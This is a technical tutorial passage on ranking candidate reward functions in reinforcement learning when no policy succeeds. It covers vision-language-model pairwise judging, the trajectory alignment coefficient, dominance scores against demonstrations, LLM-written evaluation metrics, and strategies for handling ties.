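People can often tell which of two failures came closer to succeeding, even when they can't score either one. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues based the selection step of their Gran Turismo system on such comparisons, made by a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images). The task was to win races while obeying the rules and driving in a sporting way, and they assumed no numerical task score was available during the search.

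In each round, GPT-4o writes ten rewards, and the system trains agents on five of them for a fifth of a full training run. GPT-4.1 then compares every pair of the five agents. It receives up to three minutes of each agent's driving in 15-second clips, both as video and as data from the game, and describes the two agents side by side. A language model reads all the descriptions and names the better agent. The ten verdicts go into a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each agent $i$ a strength $b_i$ such that

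$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{b_i}}{e^{b_i}+e^{b_j}}.$$

The fitted strengths are those that make the verdicts most likely. Each pair of agents meets once, so agents with more wins get higher strengths, and one mistaken verdict may not change the winner. The next round starts from the winner's reward function and a person's written comments on how the agent drove.

To check the model's verdicts, ten people who knew the game judged pairs of agents from ten of the rounds. The model's verdicts matched theirs 74.14% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 78.54% of the time. The model's agreement with them fell only to 71.48% without the video, but to 62.96% with the video alone, which is all the people had. So most of the model's skill came from the game's numbers, which a designer working from camera footage of a real robot wouldn't have. Newer models may be better at judging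 video.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues ran three versions of the system ten times each. They counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time off the course or touching other cars than GT Sophy did, the champion-level agent that Sony's experts had built for the game.

| Version | Valid agents | Agents that placed higher than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Model selects, person comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
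| One reward per round, person comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Model selects, language model comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Luck could easily explain the difference between 10 and 8, but it is an unlikely explanation for the difference between 10 and 3. A few sentences of human comment per round therefore seem to have helped more than the selection did. Without them, the agents mostly failed by bumping other cars or leaving the track, which suggests that the two models together were worse than the person at judging what counts as sporting driving.

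The judging model's input includes a description of the task, so its verdicts can change when the task does. With new descriptions, the same system produced an agent that races in reverse and one that drifts round corners. This doesn't strictly test whether the judge responds to the task, because GPT-4o also wrote new rewards for the new tasks. A designer can easily run a strict test by giving the judge the same recordings with a different task description. If the judge ranked the four corridor robots in the same order after the description changed from "reach cell 4" to "finish in cell 0", it would be responding to something other than the task.

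Two features of the set-up need care when every policy fails. The model had to name a winner in each pair, so it ranked even equally bad agents. Showing each pair in both orders, and recording a tie when the answers differ, would catch some of these false rankings. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also come from the same company, which makes shared errors more likely. A judge that uses the same criteria for good driving as the reward writer will tend to favor the resulting policies.

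### Scoring a reward by a ranking of runs

The same kind of judgement can also score the reward functions directly. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to rank some recorded runs, let each candidate reward rank the same runs by return, and measure how well the two rankings agree. Their trajectory alignment coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

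$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs of runs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X$ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y$ is the number that only the person ties.

In their example, a car has a 90% chance of driving safely and a 10% chance of crashing. If a safe drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50, this gamble has an expected reward of 4, which ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The other five pairs among the four options are ranked the way people would rank them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

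For the corridor, suppose the designer watches the four half-trained robots and ranks them DISTANCE, PROGRESS, CHECKPOINT, SURVIVAL. The cross-evaluation matrix contains every return needed for the calculation. The last column repeats the calculation for the designer of the cell-0 task, who prefers robots that finish nearer to cell 0 and ranks SURVIVAL and CHECKPOINT equally.

| Candidate | Same order | Opposite order | Tied by the reward | Coefficient | Coefficient for the cell-0 task |
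|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISTANCE | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.91 |
| PROGRESS | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 | −1 |
| CHECKPOINT | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.18 | 0 |
| SURVIVAL | 0 | 0 | 6 | undefined | undefined |

The coefficient separates the useful rewards from the useless ones even though no robot has reached the goal, and it reverses when the task is reversed. However, the gap between DISTANCE and PROGRESS means little. PROGRESS would score 1 and DISTANCE 0.91 if the original designer had also called CHECKPOINT and SURVIVAL a tie because both robots finish where they started.

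The coefficient uses only the order of returns, so multiplying a reward by 8 doesn't change the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, for processes that never end, as long as the runs in each pair start from the same distribution of states. But a task reward with correct potential-based shaping gives all failing runs the same return, so its coefficient is undefined, just like SURVIVAL's. When one successful run is added to the ranking, the correctly shaped candidate scores 0.63 and SURVIVAL scores −0.63.

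Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking runs that differ visibly in behaviour. They took theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards, and a designer whose candidates all score zero already has such agents. In the food-and-water grid from earlier experiments, coefficients from 12 runs correlated highly with coefficients from 1,200. They then gave 11 practitioners a ranking of 12 runs and asked them to choose between pairs of reward functions. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. However, the ranking came from the task score, as a stand-in for an expert's opinion. The study shows that the coefficient conveys information about the task, but it doesn't show that people can supply this information when every score is zero.

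In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation, because one of them compared 148 pairs of videos by eye. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the practitioner had seen the coefficient and in 20% when the practitioner had not. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Participants who saw the coefficient still changed the weights an average of 44 times, so the work was slow.

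They therefore had a program learn the weights from the same 148 comparisons. It maximised a smooth version of the coefficient, the average over all pairs of

$$y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_r(\tau_1) - G_r(\tau_2))\big),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person preferred run $\tau_1$ and −1 if they preferred $\tau_2$, and a large $\alpha$ makes each pair count as simply right or wrong. Agents trained on the learned weights landed on the pad 70% of the time. A designer with that many comparisons might do better to fit a new reward than to rank the old ones.

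Comparisons from a model are less reliable. The Gran Turismo system used the coefficient to choose which five of its ten rewards to train, with the vision-language model's earlier verdicts as the ranking. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues later tested how well the coefficient predicted which of two rewards would train the preferred agent. It was comfortably better than chance only with about 100 verdicts. Each run of the system had collected at most 40, so they concluded that this step had probably not helped much.

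Like EPIC and the other distances, the coefficient measures how accurate a reward is, not how easily an agent learns from it. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* describes this as an advantage, because judging a reward by the policy it trains also depends on how well the training went. The paper proposes a related coefficient that ranks policies automatically. The change-of-task test then applies to whatever produces that ranking.

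### Demonstrations

A single successful run can replace the ranking, if someone can steer the robot to the goal by hand. Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, rank rewards this way for agents that have to learn from recorded data alone and can't try anything out. A good reward should give an expert's run a higher return than other runs, and a higher return than copies of the expert's run with noise added. The dominance score of a reward is the average of two shares:

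$$D = \tfrac12\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[R(\tau_i)\le\lambda\big] + \frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\big[R(\tilde\tau_h)<\lambda\big]\right).$$

Here $R$ is the return under the candidate, the $\tau_i$ are the $N$ recorded runs, the $\tilde\tau_h$ are $H = 10{,}000$ noisy copies, and $\lambda$ is the expert's return plus a 1% tolerance. Sun and colleagues leave the last step of each copy unchanged because it often decides whether a run succeeds.

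In the corridor, the demonstration is a straight walk to cell 4. The table omits the noisy copies and the tolerance, and shows how many of the four failing runs earn no more than the demonstration.

| Candidate | Return of the walk to cell 4 | Failing runs that earn no more | Same count when the demonstration is standing in cell 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROGRESS | 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| DISTANCE | −6 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
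| CHECKPOINT | 3 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| SURVIVAL | 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Changing the demonstration changes the ranking, as it should. CHECKPOINT loses its one point because the shuttling robot earns 15 under it. If the designer had left out that robot's run, CHECKPOINT would have tied with the two useful rewards. The comparison should include runs from the policy trained on each candidate, because that policy is the most likely to have found the candidate's loopholes.

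A designer can legitimately use a candidate's own return by comparing it with the return that the same reward gives to the demonstration. When a failing policy already earns more than the successful demonstration, as under SURVIVAL and CHECKPOINT, the reward gives the policy no incentive to learn the demonstrated behaviour. The comparison uses only one reward, so units and zero points don't matter. However, it can't rank the candidates that pass, and a different way of succeeding might earn more than the demonstration did.

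In PROF, GPT-4o writes five reward functions, then revises the one with the highest dominance score by comparing it with the one with the lowest. The best reward function labels the recorded data, and a standard algorithm trains on the labels. On nine locomotion data sets, the policies' normalised scores totalled 724.8, compared with 692.4 for the same algorithm trained on the true rewards and 713.3 for the best rival method. On six maze data sets, the totals were 409.4 for PROF and 378.0 for the true rewards.

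These results show that the whole system works, but they are weaker evidence for the ranking itself. When Sun and colleagues varied the number of revisions, performance peaked after one round on the locomotion tasks and two on the mazes, then declined, even though more revisions can't lower the highest dominance score found so far. They suggest reward hacking as one cause of the decline. So past some point, a higher dominance score didn't mean a better reward.

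Half of the score may also be partly insensitive to whether the task was done. A reward for smooth movement would rank almost any smooth demonstration above its noisy copies, whatever the demonstration achieved. These experiments also used the task score to choose the expert run, which was the recorded run with the highest true return. A designer who has never seen a success has to produce one, which may be simple for opening a drawer but impossible for running a humanoid at full speed.

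### Metrics written by a language model

The option that needs the least input is to have a language model write the missing measure from a description of the task. LEARN-Opt, the system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, does this, and also uses a language model to write the candidate rewards. The model first infers from the description what good behaviour would look like and proposes something to measure. It then writes code to compute this from recorded runs and to rank the candidates by the result. The system repeats the process to get three evaluators, which vote on the best candidate in each of the following rounds.

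Scoring every policy with the same fixed evaluators is much better than ranking candidates by their own return, because a candidate can't win by using larger units. The evaluators can also distinguish between failures, for example by measuring how far a drawer has opened when the task score counts only fully open drawers.

The experiments covered five simulated robots. The system ran ten times on each, and its developers retrained agents on every final reward with new random seeds. For a four-legged robot called Ant, which has to run as fast as it can, the average speeds were:

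| Source of the reward | Best of ten runs | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's default reward | – | 7.04 |
| Eureka | 7.82 | 5.55 |
| LEARN-Opt | 8.07 | 5.30 |
| LEARN-Opt with a human-written metric | 7.49 | 7.01 |

LEARN-Opt's best rewards matched or beat Eureka's on most of the tasks, even though Eureka selected with human-written metrics. But the developers also used human-written metrics to find the best of LEARN-Opt's ten runs. A designer without such a metric can't pick out the best run and should expect a result closer to the average, which fell below the default reward on all five tasks. The last row shows that when the same system selected by human-written metrics, its average on Ant rose almost to the default, and a simulated quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46.

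LEARN-Opt passes the change-of-task test, because a new description leads to new metrics. Its weakness is that in the main experiments one small model, gpt-4.1-nano, wrote both the rewards and the metrics. If such a model treats "open the cabinet" as mostly getting the hand to the handle, it may write both rewards and metrics for reaching, and three evaluators may then vote for a robot that holds the handle of a closed door. Multiple votes from a single model add little protection, because they are likely to repeat the same mistake.

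Writing the metrics with a different model from the one that wrote the rewards should help. In one test, gpt-4.1-nano wrote the rewards and the larger gpt-4.1-mini wrote the metrics, and this was the only combination that beat the default reward for the humanoid robot. That could be due to the larger model's ability just as easily as its independence, and the two models are closely related. A person can also check the metric, since reading a few lines of code takes much less time than watching forty policies. If a demonstration exists, the metric should rank it above every failing run.

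### Keeping the tie

The designer doesn't have to rank the candidates. If all the task returns are zero and there is no outside evidence, the candidates are tied, and choosing at random is more honest than sorting them by own return. It can also work better. Suppose the corridor designer has enough compute to finish training only two candidates. Ranking by own return selects CHECKPOINT and SURVIVAL, which never reach the goal. A random pair includes at least one of PROGRESS and DISTANCE with probability 5/6.

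Evidence that separates only some of the candidates can still justify a partial ranking. The comparison with the demonstration rules out SURVIVAL and CHECKPOINT but leaves PROGRESS and DISTANCE tied, so the designer can reject the first two without ranking the other two against each other.

Training for longer may break the tie, since an early score near zero is a poor guide to a reward's potential, as *RF-Agent* also notes. In the corridor, full training separates PROGRESS and DISTANCE from the other two candidates by task return. This takes as much training again as the designer has already done, or half that if the demonstration has removed two candidates. On a real task nobody knows how much more training will be enough, so the designer has to set a limit beforehand.

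It is often quicker to make success easier to reach. If the simulator can place the robot anywhere, the designer can start every episode in cell 3, one step from the goal, and train each policy there for a short time. Most of the half-trained robots have never been in that cell, so they may behave arbitrarily at first. PROGRESS gives 1 for entering the goal and nothing for waiting, and DISTANCE subtracts 1 for every step of waiting, so both robots learn to enter the goal. The SURVIVAL robot learns to stay out, and the CHECKPOINT robot walks back to cell 1 and shuttles. The task returns are 1, 1, 0 and 0, in that order. They come from the task itself, so the change-of-task test is not a problem.

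Success from cell 3 doesn't guarantee success from cell 0. The bare task reward would work just as well from cell 3, and the designer gave up on it because it gives no guidance from further away. To find out how far each candidate's guidance extends, the designer can move the start back one cell each time the robot succeeds reliably. The comparison should include the bare task reward, because it may be enough to train the robot all the way back to cell 0 if each new start is only one step beyond a cell from which the robot already succeeds. The designer would then no longer need to choose a shaped reward.
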